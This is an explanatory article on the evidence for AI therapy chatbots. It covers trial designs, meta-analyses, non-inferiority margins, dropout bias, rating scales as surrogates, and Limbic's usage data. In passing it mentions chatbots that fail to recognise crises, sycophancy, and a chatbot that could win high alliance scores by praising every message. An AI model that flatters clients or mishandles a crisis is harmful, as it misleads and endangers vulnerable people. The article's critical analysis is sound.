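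Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. This figure compares their symptoms before and after treatment. People on the waiting list improved by more than half as much as the Therabot group over the eight weeks, so roughly half of the reduction would probably have happened without Therabot.

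The press release also quotes Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, as calling the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The college newspaper, The Dartmouth, likewise described the improvements as comparable to those from in-person therapy in its *Q&A with professor Nicholas Jacobson* (2025). The trial can't support this comparison because the researchers did not assign anyone to a therapist.

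Jacobson was comparing Therabot's results with those of human therapists in other studies, which is as indirect as the benchmark Herbener and colleagues used for their chatbot. The comparison is sound only if the participants and waiting lists in those studies were similar to Therabot's. Therabot's participants answered an advertisement for an app, and 17 of them were already receiving both medication and psychotherapy. The result is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on anxiety at four weeks is 0.38 to 1.30, so Therabot's effect could be similar to that of a mediocre therapist or an outstanding one.

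Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) accurately reported that Therabot did better than a waiting list. A more recent review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, describes the trial the same way and calls for larger trials that compare such systems with an active treatment.

Staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by a trained team. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said in the same press release that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

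### A therapy app against ChatGPT

A chatbot may outperform a waiting list for reasons unrelated to its therapeutic design. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups. One used ChatMind, an app that applies solution-focused therapy, in which the client identifies a problem and looks for a small step towards solving it. The second talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in the questionnaires. The trial had 147 participants and lasted three weeks, with nine sessions for each chatbot group.

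Compared with the third group, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 more points on the PHQ-9 and ChatGPT users by 2.47 (effect sizes of −0.47 and −0.44). Kuta and colleagues point out that both differences are smaller than about 3.3 points, a common threshold for a clinically meaningful change. The effect size between the two chatbots was only −0.03.

The 95% interval for the difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so one could be better than the other by almost as much as both were better than nothing. The trial therefore doesn't show that any attentive chatbot would work equally well. More than a third of the participants did not complete the final questionnaire, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. If ChatMind's design helps people who complete the sessions, the trial underestimates that benefit, because most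 of the ChatMind group did not complete them.

Even the main result is fragile. Kuta and colleagues tested eight hypotheses and corrected for the greater chance of a false positive. ChatMind's effect on depression had a corrected p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.09. The participants were also unusual because they were not seeking treatment and mostly had favourable attitudes to AI. Some came from a well-being app whose parent company also owns ChatMind.

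### Pooling the trials

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that averaged the results of 20 trials of generative AI, giving more weight to the more precise trials. On average, the AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 6. The average treated person is better off than 58% of the comparison group. The reduction in anxiety, 0.14 standard deviations, was small enough to be due to chance.

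The 95% interval for depression was −0.41 to −0.02, which just excludes zero. A stricter method, which allows for uncertainty in how much the trials' true effects differ, gave −0.46 to 0.04, which includes zero. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and two had a low risk. Trials are rated high-risk for faults such as heavy dropout, and averaging the trials doesn't remove the resulting bias if it tends to favour the chatbot.

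Other meta-analyses report larger effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* covers studies up to May 2023. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers trials up to May 2025. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers only chatbots that deliver CBT.

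| Meta-analysis | Trials | Effect on depression | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of studies to May 2023 | 15 | −0.64 | −1.12 to −0.17 |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | 11 | −0.46 | −1.02 to 0.10 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.17 |
| Generative AI trials that Yesil describes | 20 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |

The newest technology has the smallest effect in this table, but that is not good evidence that it works less well, because the intervals overlap and the trials had different participants and comparison groups. Eight of the ten chatbots in Yuan and colleagues' set selected prepared replies and only two generated their own, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

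The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the disagreement. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reports results for university students separately by comparison group. Against an inactive or low-intensity alternative, the effect on depression was −0.41, in favour of the chatbot. Against another conversational program, it was 0.17, slightly in favour of the other program, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.91. These averages come from only three and two comparisons, respectively, so the second could easily change. Still, a single average across trials that used waiting lists, books and other chatbots is hard to interpret because each comparison tests something different.

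An average can also hide how much results vary. Huang, Li and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. It ran from −1.50, a very large benefit, to 0.58, a moderate harm. Individual trials also disagree. For example, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a chatbot that did not reduce either condition during pregnancy or after birth.

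Meta-analyses can repeat the mistake in the Therabot headlines. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a review of 18 trials that found an effect of −0.26 on depression and described it as similar to that of face-to-face therapy. The comparison groups in those trials were mostly waiting lists, books and other information, and none was listed as a human therapist. Pooling the trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show whether chatbots match therapists.

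### How to test whether AI is as good as a therapist

An ordinary trial is designed to detect a difference, but it can miss one if it has too few participants or unreliable ratings. A developer who wanted to advertise "no significant difference from human therapists" could get that result quite reliably by recruiting 20 people.

A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the claim that the AI is not worse. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest disadvantage they would still accept as "not worse". They assume that the AI is worse by at least that much, and give up the assumption only if the data rule it out. For that, the whole 95% confidence interval for the AI's disadvantage has to lie below the margin. A small trial has a wide interval, so it usually fails to show non-inferiority.

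The table applies a margin of 3.32 points to four results. Positive numbers mean worse symptoms with AI. The third row comes from a real trial, and the other three are invented.

| 95% interval, AI minus human | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2.0 to 2.5 | The AI is non-inferior |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | The AI is worse, but by less than the margin, so still non-inferior |
| −3.62 to 5.91 | Undecided |
| 3.5 to 8.0 | The AI is worse by more than the margin |

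The second row shows that an AI can be demonstrably worse than a therapist and still count as "non-inferior". Whether that is acceptable depends on the margin, and perhaps on how much money or waiting time the AI saves.

### The Swedish trial

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a trial in which participants took a nine-week online course based on a self-help book. Most received written feedback on their homework about once a week. The researchers varied both who wrote the feedback and who participants were told had written it. At the end, participants rated how sure they were of the source on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

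| Group | Feedback from | Told it came from | People | Average rating of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| 2 | Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| 3 | AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| 4 | Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| 5 | Nobody (course only) | – | 44 | – |
| 6 | Waiting list | – | 43 | – |

OpenAI models drafted the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist reviewed every draft before it went out but never changed one. The trial doesn't show what would happen without a reviewer to stop a dangerous message. Ten psychology students in their final semester and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback, so the "human therapist" in the comparison was usually a student close to qualifying.

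The researchers measured social anxiety with the Social Phobia Inventory, a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Participants started at about 40. The margin was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. After treatment, the AI groups scored an estimated 1.15 points higher (slightly worse) than the human groups, with a 95% interval from −3.62 to 5.91.

That interval contains zero, so the trial did not show that AI feedback is worse. It also extends past 3.32, so the trial did not show that AI feedback is non-inferior. Because it extends below −3.32 as well, the AI could even be better by more than the margin. In a Bayesian analysis, Hlynsson and colleagues estimated a 79% probability that the difference is smaller than the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that the AI is worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that it is better by more than the margin. A small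 difference is therefore most likely, but the evidence is not yet enough for a clinic that needs strong assurance before it replaces its therapists.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reported that social anxiety improved "almost equally" whether AI or a human provided the support. This describes the estimates fairly, but a reader could take it to mean that the trial proved the two equivalent, which it did not. Per Carlbring, one of the three researchers, adds the necessary qualification further down the page that they have not shown that AI can replace psychologists.

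Two facts call for some caution. The researchers registered the study publicly in April 2026, the month recruitment ended, so outsiders can't use the registry to confirm that the researchers fixed the margin before the data came in. Carlbring has also received fees from OpenAI. Neither is a strong reason to doubt the numbers, since the paper openly reports that its main test did not succeed.

### Four answers from the same data

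The estimated difference of 1.15 points is much smaller than the raw difference. The average final scores were 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback, which puts the AI 4.0 points behind, more than the margin. The two differences don't match because only 48 of the 88 people in each pair of groups completed the final questionnaire.

| Analysis | People | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 96 who finished | 4.0 |
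| Change since the start | 96 who finished | 2.6 |
| Final scores, adjusted for starting scores | 96 who finished | 3.12 (−1.24 to 7.48) |
| Model that uses all weekly scores | All 176 | 1.15 (−3.62 to 5.91) |

Among people who finished, those with human feedback had started about 1.4 points lower, which explains part of the raw gap. The rest of the discrepancy comes from how the analyses treat people who dropped out.

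Dropout can make two equally good treatments appear to differ. In an invented example, a human group and an AI group each have ten people who start with a score of 40. In each group, five improve quickly and end at 20, and five improve slowly and end at 30, so the true average for both groups is 25. Three slow improvers get discouraged and leave the human group, and its remaining members average 22.9. Three fast improvers feel well enough to stop and leave the AI group, and its remaining members average 27.1. The final scores therefore show a gap of more than four points.

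Weekly scores help correct this. If a woman's score fell from 40 to 28 in five weeks and she then left, a model can estimate her final score from her own progress and that of people with similar records who stayed. This is why Hlynsson and colleagues rely mainly on the model. But it assumes that people who left carried on much like the similar people who stayed. If some left because the feedback after their last questionnaire upset them, researchers could not tell from the data.

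The model is the best of the four analyses, since random assignment is a good reason to prefer one that includes everyone. But it still relies partly on guesswork about the 45% of people whose final scores are missing. All four analyses lean towards human feedback, and the lean is smallest in the one that depends most on assumptions about missing people. A modest human advantage is therefore quite plausible.

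### Does the feedback help at all?

Even if nobody had dropped out, there would be a larger problem, because participants in the AI and human groups took the same nine-week course, which may account for nearly all of the improvement. Together, the five treated groups scored 13.64 points lower than the waiting list, a very large effect (−1.23). But the four groups with feedback did no better than the group that took the course alone, scoring 0.96 points higher (interval −4.69 to 6.60).

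If human feedback has no effect, AI feedback can match it without having any effect either. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that their trial may lack *assay sensitivity*, the ability to tell a useful treatment from a useless one. They cite an earlier meta-analysis in which human guidance was slightly better than technological guidance, so it would be premature to conclude that feedback is worthless. Only 20 of the 44 people who took the course alone gave final scores, and the interval still includes a benefit of up to 4.69 points.

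The non-inferiority margin should be smaller than the benefit of what the AI replaces, so researchers need a good estimate of that benefit first. In this trial, the AI replaced only the feedback, so the margin of 3.32 points should be compared with the benefit of human feedback, not with the 13.64 points that separate treatment from waiting. If human feedback provides a benefit of 2 points, AI feedback could provide none of it and still count as non-inferior.

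Some trials compare an AI with a therapist and have no third group. If both groups improve by 8 points, the reader can't tell whether both treatments worked or the participants would have improved anyway. Adding a waiting-list group would show which, but the trial would need more participants, and some of them would have to wait for help.

### What participants believed

Before the trial, 74% of the people the researchers screened rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. Low expectations can weaken a treatment. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with social anxiety took a real drug but were told it was an active placebo. Fewer than a third as many responded as when people knew what the drug was. If beliefs about AI work the same way, an AI could do worse than a therapist just because clients were told it was an AI.

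Giving two groups false information about the source of the feedback made it possible to test the effect of the label. Being told that the feedback came from an AI changed anxiety symptoms by only −0.73 points (interval −5.52 to 4.06), a slight decrease. It had no detectable effect on the therapeutic alliance either, although labels do affect how people rate single messages.

Carlbring suggests that the barrier to AI in therapy may lie more in expectations than in results, but this goes further than the trial's evidence. The false labels only partly convinced people. Those who received AI feedback labelled as human rated its source at 35 on average, so on the whole they suspected an AI. Only people given correctly labelled human feedback leaned towards thinking it came from a human, and only slightly. The trial therefore compared people who were fairly sure they had an AI with people who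 were unsure, which could hide a real effect of belief. The recruitment material also mentioned AI, which may have deterred people with the lowest opinion of it from taking part.

All participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. When the researchers later offered to reveal the true source, only about a fifth of participants wanted to know.

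### How many people a trial needs

The Swedish trial stopped early, with 263 people instead of the planned 480. The usual formula shows how much that matters. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

with the margin in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority if the AI and the therapists really are equally good. For a margin of 0.30, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people in each group.

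The original plan would have put about 160 people in the AI groups and 160 in the human groups, which is nearly enough. The trial enrolled 88 on each side and collected final scores from 48 on each side. Hlynsson and colleagues put its power at 50 to 60%, which matches the power formula for 88 people per group with no dropout. The actual result was more uncertain than that calculation assumes. With an interval as wide as the one they found, the AI would have had to do about 1.4 points better than the therapists to pass, and the chance of that was under 30% if the two were equally good.

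Researchers would need to enrol about 320 people per group to get 175 final scores in each at the same dropout rate. The number needed also rises quickly if the AI is slightly worse than therapists or the margin is stricter.

| True disadvantage of the AI | Margin | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 392 |
| None | 0.15 | 697 |

Repeated measurements can reduce the required sample sizes somewhat, and differences between therapists can raise them. Most of the trials described here were far smaller than the formula requires. Their size is reasonable for a comparison with a waiting list, where researchers hope for a large effect, but much too small to support a claim that AI is as good as a human.

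### Harms, follow-up and replaced models

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If none of 106 users is harmed in a particular way, the true rate could still be almost 3%, or about 28,000 in a million users. Researchers also tend to exclude the people most at risk. The Swedish trial excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. Someone who downloads a chatbot at home is not screened in this way. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites research in which companion chatbots outside clinical settings failed to recognise or properly handle signs of a crisis.

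The rate of harm also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per user. Therabot's users sent about 27,500 messages, and staff had to correct 13 of its replies. That is about one reply in 2,100 if Therabot replied once to each message. If each correction involved a different user, about one user in eight received a reply that a professional thought needed correcting.

Asking participants about negative effects is useful, but a count of them doesn't distinguish distress that is part of helpful treatment from harm caused by bad advice. In the Swedish trial, people with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects and people with human feedback 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common was increased anxiety, which nearly half of the participants reported. Treatment for social anxiety involves facing feared situations, so some of this anxiety probably came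 from doing the exercises.

Researchers have described many possible harms without measuring how common they are. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports on a review by Alexander Diel and colleagues that found 22 types of harm in 119 papers. The review concluded that it was unclear how often false statements, bias and sycophancy occur and how each affects users.

Most trials also end too soon to show whether improvements last. The trial of the two Woebot versions ran for two weeks, Kuta and colleagues' for three, and Therabot's for eight. Yesil reports that few of the 20 generative AI trials followed participants beyond three months. A waiting list makes long follow-up harder, because researchers can't ethically keep people waiting for a year. In the Swedish trial, people on the waiting list got the course after nine weeks, which left no untreated group for comparison.

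Developers replace models while trials are still under way or awaiting publication. Kuta and colleagues' participants used versions of GPT-4o between November 2024 and February 2025, but the results appeared in April 2026. By then, Hlynsson and colleagues had switched their trial to GPT-5.1, after using a model that they call o4 for the first weeks. Their estimate therefore averages two models, and participants who joined early received a slightly different treatment from those who joined late.

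A newer model will often be more capable, but it may not be a better therapist. It might write longer replies, agree with clients more readily or handle a crisis differently. Researchers could keep their results relevant for longer by continuing a trial through each update and randomly assigning new clients to the old or new model. They would need a developer willing to keep the old model running.

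## Whether high ratings predict better outcomes

A trial takes months, and the developer may replace the model before it ends, so researchers would often prefer to have raters score some sessions. The scores are enough if they can stand in for clients' recovery. A *surrogate measure* is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, which would take years to count.

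A good surrogate correlates with the outcome, and changing the surrogate also changes the outcome. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack met only the first condition. Survivors who had many of them were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned survivors to these drugs or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more people died on the drugs than on the placebo.

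For therapy, researchers need to know whether clients of highly rated therapists recover better, and whether raising a therapist's rating improves recovery. Developers who train a model to score higher on the CTRS are assuming that raising the score will help clients.

### Do clients of highly rated therapists do better?

Researchers have mostly studied three ratings. Observers usually rate *adherence*, which is how closely a therapist keeps to the techniques a treatment prescribes, and *competence*, which is how skilfully the therapist uses them. Clients usually rate the *therapeutic alliance*, which is their bond with the therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. They do this by responding to statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

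*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies and found almost no relation between outcomes and either therapists' adherence to the treatment method or their competence in delivering it. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies and found a small correlation between competence and outcomes. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients and found a larger correlation between outcomes and the alliance between therapist and client.

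The last column of the table shows what each correlation would mean for clients with above-average and below-average ratings, assuming that half of all clients recover and that ratings and outcomes follow bell curves.

| Rating | Meta-analysis | Correlation with outcome (95% interval) | Recovery, higher-rated half against lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 51% against 49% |
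| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 52% against 48% |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% against 48% |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 55% against 45% |
| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.28 (0.26 to 0.30) | 59% against 41% |

Power and colleagues suggest that older studies found a weaker link between competence and outcome because they measured competence crudely, for example by counting how often a therapist offered a certain kind of interpretation. The link also seems to depend on the type of treatment. They cite a 2014 meta-analysis of seven CBT studies that found a correlation of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. In their own data, the correlation was strongest in cognitive therapy and in the treatment of anxiety, and it was negative for addiction. Competence ratings may therefore predict outcomes better for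 a CBT chatbot that treats depression than the overall average suggests.

The correlation of 0.17 comes from studies that ignored which clients shared a therapist. In seven studies that took this into account, the correlation was only 0.03. One explanation is that raters give warm therapists higher competence scores, and that these therapists' clients recover because of the warmth. Similarly, Webb and colleagues found that competence predicted outcomes better in studies that did not control for the alliance. But the seven studies had only 517 clients in total, and their 95% interval (−0.15 to 0.21) includes 0.17, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

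The alliance result is the most solid of the three, but its size depends on when clients rate the alliance. After adjustment for other differences between studies, the correlation with outcome was 0.22 for ratings from the first five sessions and 0.30 for ratings from near the end. Clients who are already recovering may well think more highly of their therapist, so the early figure better shows how well the alliance predicts outcome. The alliance predicted independent observers' ratings of outcome (0.22) almost as well as clients' own (0.25), so clients who give favourable answers on every form can't explain much of the result.

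The correlation doesn't seem to require meeting in person. It was again 0.28 in 23 samples of clients who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone. These studies all date from 2017 or earlier, so they don't show whether the correlation holds when the therapist is a language model.

### Why the correlations may be too low or too high

Noise in the ratings weakens their correlation with anything else. If researchers know how reliable both measures are, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

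corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome measure)

*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions* (Maaß, Witthöft and colleagues, 2025) reports reliabilities of 0.51 to 0.74 for competence ratings on a German version of the CTRS, with 0.62 for the first session. Hlynsson and colleagues report 0.84 for the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. To correct for measurement error, the observed correlation is divided by the square root of 0.62 × 0.84, which is 0.72. A correlation of 0.17 then becomes 0.24, and 0.07 becomes 0.10.

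Even the corrected correlation may be an underestimate. The 0.62 measures only how well raters agree about a session, and the rated sessions may not be typical of the whole treatment. The studies that Power and colleagues pooled rated only about a third of sessions on average. But the corrected correlation assumes ratings without error, so a clinic that hires therapists based on one noisy score has to rely on the uncorrected correlation.

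The correlation is also weaker when therapists are similar in competence. Clinical trials train and supervise their therapists until most are fairly good, so differences in competence explain less of why some clients do better than others. When a correlation is small, halving the spread of competence scores roughly halves it. A correlation of 0.10 among a trial's therapists could be about 0.20 in ordinary clinics if competence varies twice as much there. Power and colleagues expect a stronger relation in routine care for this reason.

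*The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* summarises a study by Branson and colleagues. Outcomes did not rise steadily with therapists' competence, but the most competent 10% had the best outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. A competence rating could therefore help to identify a very poor therapist but be of little use for comparing the 80% in the middle.

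The Stockholm study in which 22 of 29 therapists passed the competence threshold, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, also took place in routine care, and it found no relation between competence and outcome. But it had only 85 clients. With that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant, so a correlation of 0.17 would probably have gone undetected. The study also measured competence in role-plays with an actor, and the therapists may have treated their own clients differently.

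Clients can raise the correlation between competence and outcome. Maaß and colleagues found that clients who were more open, attentive and friendly in sessions had therapists with higher competence scores. Some therapists may encourage this behaviour, but an engaged client also makes any therapist look skilful and is probably more likely to recover. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between clients, and the correction for unreliability would magnify this part along with the rest.

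### Does raising a rating help clients?

Earlier studies of competence and outcome were all correlational and so could not show cause, as the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *The importance of competence-feedback for therapy outcome* points out. The German research agency funded the project described there, which tried to raise competence directly. *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* reports the resulting trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 67 trainee therapists to receive feedback on their competence or not. The trainees gave 114 clients with major depression 20 sessions of CBT each.

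Maaß and colleagues reported that feedback raised therapists' competence ratings but did not further reduce their clients' depression or improve the therapeutic alliance. Therapists in the feedback group received their rating-scale scores and brief written suggestions after sessions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The other therapists received feedback only after treatment ended. Both groups had ordinary supervision.

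This is the closest thing in human therapy to tuning a chatbot for the CTRS, and the result is discouraging. The obvious explanation is that competence doesn't affect outcomes, but there are two other possibilities. The raters gave the feedback themselves, so they knew which therapists were getting it and may have seen improvement because they expected it. The therapists may also have learned to do what scores well on the scale without getting better at the rest of the job.

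The trial was also far too small to detect a modest benefit. If the feedback raised competence by a full standard deviation, which would be a large gain, and the observed correlation of 0.17 were entirely causal, clients would do 0.17 standard deviations better. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 540 clients per group, and the trial had fewer than 60. It would probably have detected a benefit of half a standard deviation, so it is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but a small one remains almost as plausible as before.

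Nobody can run the equivalent trial for the alliance. Flückiger and colleagues note that assigning clients to a bad relationship with their therapist would be unethical, and that it isn't clear what doing so would mean, since client and therapist create the alliance together. The evidence that the alliance helps clients is therefore indirect. In 66 studies, adjusting for factors such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they had improved early on reduced the correlation between alliance and outcome only from 0.25 to 0.22. Other researchers have followed the same clients from session to session and found that symptoms tend to fall after the alliance improves. In the Swedish trial of AI feedback, a stronger alliance similarly predicted later improvement, but not the reverse.

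This makes it fairly likely that a good alliance helps people recover. It is less clear that every way of raising alliance scores would help. A therapist could earn a client's trust and high scores by noticing what the client is afraid to say, while a chatbot could earn them by praising every message. The studies of human therapists contain little evidence about whether the chatbot's method helps people recover.

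### What a higher score is worth

Suppose competence has a correlation of 0.1 with outcome, the same relation holds for AI, and an AI system scores one standard deviation above therapists on competence. The best prediction is that its clients will do 0.1 standard deviations better than the therapists' clients. On the 27-point PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 6, that is 0.6 points. The AI would have to score 5.5 standard deviations above therapists for the predicted difference to reach 3.3 points, the threshold Kuta and colleagues used for a meaningful change.

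The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its last column shows how many people a trial would need in each group to detect the difference with 80% power.

| Correlation | Expected advantage from a lead of one standard deviation | Points on the PHQ-9 | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 3,200 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1,568 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 543 |
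| 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.7 | 200 |

These predictions are slightly too low if the AI's lead is an average over many sessions, because averaging cancels most of the noise in the ratings. Dividing them by the reliability of the ratings corrects for this. With a reliability of 0.62, the predicted advantage at a correlation of 0.10 rises to 0.16, or about one point on the PHQ-9.

The same arithmetic makes the disagreement between the two CBT studies somewhat less important. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below therapists. At a correlation of 0.17, its clients should do about 0.05 standard deviations worse, or 0.3 points on the PHQ-9, which no client would notice. So a low average score on the CTRS is nearly as weak a reason to reject a system as a high one is to adopt it. However, rare but dangerous replies barely affect an average, and raters can still find them by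 reading transcripts.

The larger uncertainty is whether ratings predict outcomes for AI at all, especially for a model whose developers trained it on the rating scale. AI therapy also differs from human therapy in ways unrelated to skill in a session. Clients can open an app at three in the morning, which may help, but they may also find it easier to skip homework when no person will ask about it. Either effect could easily be larger than 0.1 standard deviations.

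Researchers could test whether high ratings predict better recovery by recording both in trials of many AI systems. If the systems with higher ratings also produced better recovery across, for example, ten trials, a developer would have some basis for judging a new system by ratings alone. One trial is not enough, because a system could have high ratings and good results for unrelated reasons.

### How much depends on the therapist

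A rating of a therapist's general skill can predict clients' outcomes only to the extent that those outcomes depend on which therapist they see. A 2013 review by Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel attributed about 5% of the variation in outcomes to the therapist. The share was somewhat higher in ordinary practice than in clinical trials. Most of the rest comes from the clients, their circumstances and measurement error.

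Differences between therapists that explain 5% of the variance in outcomes are large enough to matter to a clinic that treats thousands of people. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, so clients of a therapist who is one standard deviation better than average can expect to do 0.22 standard deviations better, or 1.3 points on the PHQ-9. Clients of the top 10% of therapists would do about 0.39 standard deviations better than average, or 2.4 points.

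The 0.22 is also the highest correlation that even a perfect measure of a therapist's general skill could have with individual clients' outcomes. Compared with that maximum, the 0.17 for competence looks less weak. The correlation for the alliance can exceed 0.22 because the same therapist gets on better with some clients than with others.

These figures also help to interpret non-inferiority margins. The margin in the Swedish trial was 0.30 standard deviations. In a trial of full therapy, an AI that was worse than the average therapist by that amount would be less effective than about nine out of ten therapists.

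The best therapists are hard to identify because one client's outcome is weak evidence of a therapist's effectiveness. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of averages over several raters, also applies to averages over several clients. If therapists account for 5% of the variation in outcomes, a therapist's average over 10 clients has a reliability of 0.34. It takes 20 clients to reach 0.51 and 76 to reach 0.80. Many therapists would need years to treat 76 people with similar problems.

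Suppose researchers track 20 therapists with 10 clients each and choose the one with the best results as the benchmark for an AI. That therapist will typically appear to be 0.71 standard deviations better than average, or 4.3 points on the PHQ-9. Most of this is luck, and the true advantage will average about 0.25 standard deviations, or 1.5 points. Comparing the AI with the therapist's past results would therefore overstate the therapist's skill. Testing both on new clients would avoid this problem, but the therapist is probably good rather than exceptional, so a headline about beating the best therapist would be misleading.

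### Limbic's users

Data from Limbic seem to link better AI therapy directly to recovery. Besides the single-session experiment, Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations between the company's app and 8,920 people in ordinary use. Some had downloaded a well-being app in North America, and others were patients of NHS Talking Therapies, a British public service, who used the app alongside treatment from a human therapist.

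The analysis compared people by how much they had been exposed to Limbic's clinical reasoning software. Limbic reported that 51.7% of those with the highest exposure recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 32.8% of those with lower exposure. Greater exposure was also associated with higher scores for clinical quality and better feedback from users. The difference of 19 percentage points in recovery would be very impressive if the software had caused it.

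But nobody assigned people to high or low exposure. The software does little while a user chats freely and is most active during structured therapy sessions, so exposure depends heavily on what each person chose to do in the app. The link with clinical quality also partly reflects the scoring scale, which rewards agendas and homework and is therefore likely to give structured sessions more points.

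Differences in motivation alone could produce the gap in recovery. Suppose the software has no effect, and 60% of motivated people recover compared with 25% of the others. If 76% of the high-exposure group and 22% of the low-exposure group are motivated, their recovery rates will be 51.6% and 32.7%, almost exactly the published figures. But the groups would have to differ this much in motivation for it to explain the whole gap. If the shares were 60% and 40%, motivation would explain 7 of the 19 points.

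Severity could also contribute, because someone with severe depression may find it hard to concentrate on a structured session and may just chat or close the app. NHS services normally count people as recovered when their symptom scores fall from above a clinical cut-off to below it. If Limbic did the same, people who started just above the cut-off needed less improvement to count as recovered. But people in great distress may also seek out more help, in which case the comparison would make the software look less effective than it is.

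It is hard to tell whether exposure causes recovery, because recovery can also lead to more exposure. A user who feels better after two weeks has a reason to continue, while one who feels no better may give up. People who stay for the full ten weeks also have more time to recover on their own. Among the NHS patients, those who kept using the app may also have been the ones who kept attending appointments with their therapists.

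Researchers can adjust for severity at the start, and to some extent for persistence, by comparing people with similar initial scores and similar time in the app. Motivation is much harder to measure, and having thousands of users doesn't remove the bias it causes. Even a steady rise in recovery with exposure wouldn't rule out that bias, because motivation could rise with exposure too. An earlier Limbic study, *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that the company's app helped people more when they used it more often, and the same doubts apply.

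*AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), Limbic's own randomized trial, compared its app with digital CBT workbooks. People used the app 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long, yet over six weeks it was only "as safe and effective" as the workbooks. If use helped as much as the deployment data suggest, so much extra use should have produced some visible advantage. The trial doesn't refute the later analysis, because it compared two products rather than two levels of clinical reasoning, and six weeks may have been too short. But it shows that a large increase in engagement need not bring a matching improvement in symptoms.

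Limbic could separate the software's effect from its users' habits by randomly giving half of new users the app with its clinical reasoning software and the other half the same language model without it, as it did for single sessions. The researchers would have to count everyone in their assigned group, including those who stopped after a day, because comparing only those who continued would again mix the software's effect with users' persistence.

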